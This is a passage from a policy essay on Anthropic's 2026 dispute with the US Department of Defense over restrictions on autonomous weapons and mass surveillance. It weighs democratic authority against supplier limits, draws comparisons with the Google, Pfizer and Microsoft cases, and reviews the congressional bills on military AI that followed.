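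Anthropic's actual position was milder, since it wanted to keep the existing terms and offered to help with a handover. The Department still had to consider that Anthropic might not supply the next model.

A government can protect itself against that risk by paying for a second supplier or negotiating a period of continued service after a contract ends. Unlike a third-party ban, both measures deal with the dependence directly.

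## Whether suppliers should set limits on state use

A government's decision to drop a supplier, or a supplier's decision to forbid certain uses of its product, may be lawful but unwise. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin ruled for the company and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department, but neither decided whether the company's two restrictions were a good idea or whether the Department had made a sensible choice.

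### Who answers for military decisions

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, withhold money or change the law. But nobody elected Dario Amodei, and a soldier's family who think his rules endanger troops can't vote him out. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) quotes a 27 February post in which President Trump put this crudely, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the Department obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, made the point more soberly in April, writing that authority over the military belongs to the president and the Department, not to a technology company.

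The argument for leaving these decisions to elected officials holds even when the officials are unwise. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver argued that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. A general who thinks a war is a mistake may advise against it but may not quietly fight a different one. If a general with thirty years' experience has to defer to civilians, a software company seems to have an even weaker claim to decide what the military does.

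But a company, unlike a general, is not part of the chain of command. Anthropic declined to let the Department build autonomous weapons with Claude, which left officials free to build them with something else.

How reassuring that is depends on how many suppliers the government has. If only one company could make a good enough model, it could in practice decide national policy by refusing, whatever its contract said about respecting military authority. By Hegseth's own account, the Department had many other suppliers in February 2026, so officials still made the decision. A supplier with no rivals should be much more reluctant to impose its own limits.

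Legislators are elected officials too, and Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to accept every lawful use. The demand came from Hegseth's January instruction to his own staff, so Anthropic was resisting one secretary's purchasing policy. The President's talk of the Constitution was therefore an exaggeration, although Anthropic has no democratic mandate of its own.

### Depending on terms that can change

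A commander needs to know before an operation what a tool will do, and few customers would want to plan a war around a product that depends on updates from a supplier they are in open dispute with. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which contained safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. By then relations were so bad that Amodei had publicly called some of the Department's statements "completely false".

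The worry that a supplier could shut off or restrict a system the government relies on predates this dispute, and it extends to companies without moral objections. SpaceX and other companies had proposed to own parts of Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, and license them to the Pentagon as a subscription. The proposal raised fears that contractors could cut off or limit such systems "for arbitrary reasons". According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, a section of the annual defence policy bill appeared to reject the idea by reserving the function for federal employees and the armed forces. A supplier that restricts its product for humane reasons creates some of the same dependence.

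However, this is an argument against terms that change, and a limit can be fixed. An air force can plan around the maximum altitude of its aircraft because it knows the figure in advance. Anthropic's two restrictions had applied to Department work from the start, and the Department later changed its requirements. A supplier that wants to set limits can meet most of the objection by promising not to add new ones during the contract and to keep supplying the model for a set period after the contract ends. It can't promise that its next model will come on the same terms, so a customer that needs ten years of certainty has a reason to look elsewhere.

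The Department therefore had good grounds to choose another model for weapons and for any system that might suddenly need a forbidden use, but weaker grounds to do so for most other work. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, for example, and summarising intercepted messages doesn't require a model that can also fire missiles. In the middle of a war, the Department stopped using Claude, which Hegseth had praised, even for tasks that neither side disputed. It gained a single rule for all its AI suppliers. Such a rule has some value to a very large organisation, but probably not enough to justify the trouble of replacing a model that commanders had come to rely on.

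### What the law leaves open

Officials also argued that the restrictions were unnecessary. On 26 February the Department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

If the Department had no interest in either use, a promise not to pursue them would have constrained it little. The Department answered that a promise lets the supplier argue about borderline cases, and that government lawyers and judges should interpret the law. That is a fair complaint about vague wording, but Anthropic could have addressed it by defining the two uses more precisely.

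The harder problem is that the law permits much of what an ordinary person would call mass surveillance. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, described some of it to the D.C. Circuit and, in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), called the Department's assurance about lawful use "cold comfort".

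Their examples come from within the Department. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow any of them elsewhere. The company X-Mode paid app developers to include its code, then sold the resulting location data to military customers. The apps included a Muslim prayer app and a dating app. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and other components bought records that can show which websites a person visits. Defense Intelligence Agency policy requires only the approval of the agency's own officials to search its database of American phone locations.

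Purchased phone location trails may have no names attached, but the ACLU and CDT warn that AI can quickly link them to named people and add where those people work and worship and what they say online. A panel reporting to the Director of National Intelligence saw the problem in January 2022, before chatbots became popular. It wrote that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had had that effect.

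This shows that "lawful" is a loose limit, and that a company that wants a stricter one has a reason to write its own. It does not show that the Department planned to use Claude in this way.

Congress may also be choosing not to act, though. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. A defender of state authority can say that Congress knew about these purchases and left them alone, so a company that forbids use of the purchased data is trying to impose by contract a limit that its side failed to get through Congress. But Congress's failure to ban an activity doesn't oblige anyone to help with it.

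*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a human decision about each strike. A commander can assess an area and launch a weapon that then operates alone. Senior officials must normally approve such a system before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

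Congress has mostly asked to be informed of these decisions. The Department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, brief them within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves, but it does not need the committees' permission. In June the President ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. Because the government can rewrite the directive whenever it likes, it can't expect a supplier to accept the directive as a substitute for a promise.

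### Unfit for the job, or wrong to do

A supplier that refuses because its product is unreliable makes a factual claim. Anthropic trained Claude, has watched it fail in testing and probably knows more than any customer about how it fails, though the Department knows more about combat. Anthropic's knowledge clearly gives it a duty to warn, but it is less obvious that Anthropic should also forbid the use, since adults may normally buy a risky tool if they understand the risk.

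With weapons, the people at risk are often civilians and the customer's own troops, who never agreed to the risk. The Department answers that the alternative may be worse. If a missile is ten seconds from a ship, a system that picks the right target nine times out of ten may be better than a sailor who can't react in time.

A supplier that restricts a use because its product is unreliable should therefore state what goes wrong and what test result would be good enough to lift the restriction. Otherwise the customer can't tell whether the supplier is worried about the product or dislikes the use. Suppliers had some reason to be cautious, because Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

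An independent tester would be a better judge than either the supplier or the Department. The Department has one, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

A moral refusal is different because no test can settle it. A model that profiled every American accurately would alarm opponents of mass surveillance more than one that often misidentified people. Engineers have no special expertise on the moral question, so the company can't ask others to defer to its judgment. It can rely only on the ordinary freedom to turn down work, even for reasons others find foolish.

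Suppliers also have good reason to care about foreseeable uses. Someone who sells a kitchen knife isn't responsible for a later stabbing, but that changes if the buyer said he planned to stab someone. The Department didn't tell Anthropic that it would carry out either use, but it insisted on being free to do so, and Anthropic could reasonably decide that signing would make it partly responsible if the Department did.

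Moral refusals can also be profitable. The D.C. Circuit noted evidence that Anthropic had gained from its stand. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app had reached second place in the app store, and one trade publication suggested that the lost contract might be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". Anthropic may also have been sincere, and it couldn't have known beforehand how customers would react. But when a supplier appeals to conscience, a customer should check whether it also turns down profitable work when doing so brings no publicity.

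### If a rival will supply the same thing

OpenAI announced its deal with the Department within hours, so Anthropic's refusal seems to have achieved nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that adding up the consequences leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do.

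That is easier to accept about George than about a corporation, which has no conscience apart from those of the people who run it and work there. But a company that ignores their consciences may lose staff.

The objection also assumes that the state can easily replace a supplier that refuses, which is often wrong. A replacement may cost more, arrive later or work less well, and one refusal may encourage others. In 2016, for example, Pfizer barred the use of its medicines in lethal injections, after many other manufacturers had done the same. Executions were lawful in the states concerned, and voters there had elected the officials who carried them out. The states looked for other drugs, passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret and in some cases changed methods, as Alabama did when it carried out an execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024.

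So a refusal by most of an industry can obstruct a government when one company's refusal can't, which also strengthens the democratic objection. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2015, Justice Samuel Alito described the campaign to cut off execution drugs as a "guerrilla war" against the death penalty. If every leading AI company adopted Anthropic's terms, officials could make a similar complaint about restrictions on autonomous weapons.

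### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

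Google refused in about the least disruptive way a supplier can. It finished the work it had agreed to do and gave the Department months to find a replacement.

The Department continued Maven without Google. Palantir became the main contractor, and Maven grew into the system through which the military later used Claude. Some officials complained, and General Joseph Dunford, then the country's most senior military officer, publicly criticised Google for working in China while it backed away from work with the Pentagon. But the Department did not exclude Google, which won a share of a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion in 2022 and received one of the Department's AI awards in July 2025.

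By then Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, in February 2025. Its refusal had lasted less than seven years and hadn't stopped the programme, though the protest probably encouraged the Department to adopt ethical principles for AI in 2020. A company's principles can be temporary too, which is one more reason not to rely on them to protect the public.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

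In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report in a review, and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

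Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and didn't read the unit's files. Anthropic had much less information about the use of Claude Gov, which ran on other companies' systems.

The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to supply cybersecurity services to Israel. The surveillance may well have continued elsewhere, but the unit had to move an enormous archive quickly, and the public learned that the archive existed. Journalists deserve most of the credit for that disclosure, since Microsoft began its review only after they published.

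This case also supports the Department's worry. Microsoft was able to cut off a military customer during a war because the services ran on its own servers. Smith's announcement gives defence ministries a good reason to insist on running models where the supplier can't reach them, as the Department already did with Claude.

| Supplier | What it refused | How it refused | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
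| Google, 2018 | Further work on drone footage analysis | Let the contract expire | Used other contractors, and later hired Google again for other work |
| Pfizer, 2016 | Use of its drugs in executions | Restricted distribution | States sought other drugs and methods, and kept suppliers secret |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Storage and AI services linked to mass surveillance | Disabled services in use | The unit moved its data and reportedly turned to a rival |
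| Anthropic, 2026 | A contract without its two restrictions | Declined new terms and offered a handover | The Department replaced Claude, excluded the company and tried to cut off its customers |

In the first three cases, the state dealt with the refusal mainly by finding another source. The Department did the same in 2026, so it gained little from the further measures, except perhaps by warning other suppliers.

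### Who took which side in court

Anthropic drew support from groups that rarely agree with one another. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit accepted twelve outside briefs, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and one from OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity. Both groups backed Anthropic, the employees even though OpenAI had accepted the Department's business. The officers' support matters because they have no obvious wish to weaken the military's authority.

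Catholic moral theologians, former national security officials and former judges also filed briefs. The America First Policy Institute supported the government.

Support for Anthropic in court did not always mean support for its restrictions. TechNet and three other trade associations filed a brief together, mainly out of concern about contracting. They warned that technology companies would reconsider selling to the government if an agency could turn a disagreement over terms into a security finding. A company could agree with this warning and still sell the Department a model for any lawful use.

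The ACLU and CDT came closer to defending the restrictions themselves. They called Anthropic's commitment to limits on AI "laudable" and said its push for those limits was critical to privacy, but their brief did not address autonomous weapons.

### Bills on the two uses

A supplier that refuses publicly can alert legislators to a gap in the law while there is still time to fill it. That seems to have happened here, at least in part, as Democratic senators introduced five proposals on military AI in the weeks before 10 June. Liang attributes the interest to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, and describes both the "any lawful use" instruction and the measures against Anthropic. Congress would have had less to debate if the company had signed without objecting publicly.

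The proposal that has gone furthest is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill for 2027. It largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrows from another by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted to keep humans in charge of lethal force. Republicans on the committee accepted the text.

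The bill would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules are looser than Anthropic's limits. An operator who can stop a weapon does not have to approve each strike. The committee otherwise urged the Department to "maximize uses" of such technology. Basumallik and colleagues note that the text doesn't say whether the Department could still waive its reviews. Liang finds the text less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. A supplier that wanted both of Anthropic's limits would still have to write them into its contract.

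The House committee's version leaves more for the Department to decide. The Department would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying the commander responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. It would also need guidelines for AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Much of the military's current use of AI falls into this category.

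Other proposals were more direct. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The Senate committee left out that ban. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) named both disputed uses among the risks of advanced AI: weapons that engage targets without meaningful human control, and domestic surveillance that raises constitutional or privacy problems.

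In late October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include strong limits in the defence bill. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December, so neither of Anthropic's restrictions is law.

A statute would answer several objections to limits set by suppliers. Elected legislators would have chosen the limit, and it would bind the Department whichever model it bought, so a rival couldn't win the contract by dropping it. A statutory limit would also be easier to enforce. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department used Claude Gov, whereas the Senate text would create a record of system failures and near misses that congressional committees could ask to examine.
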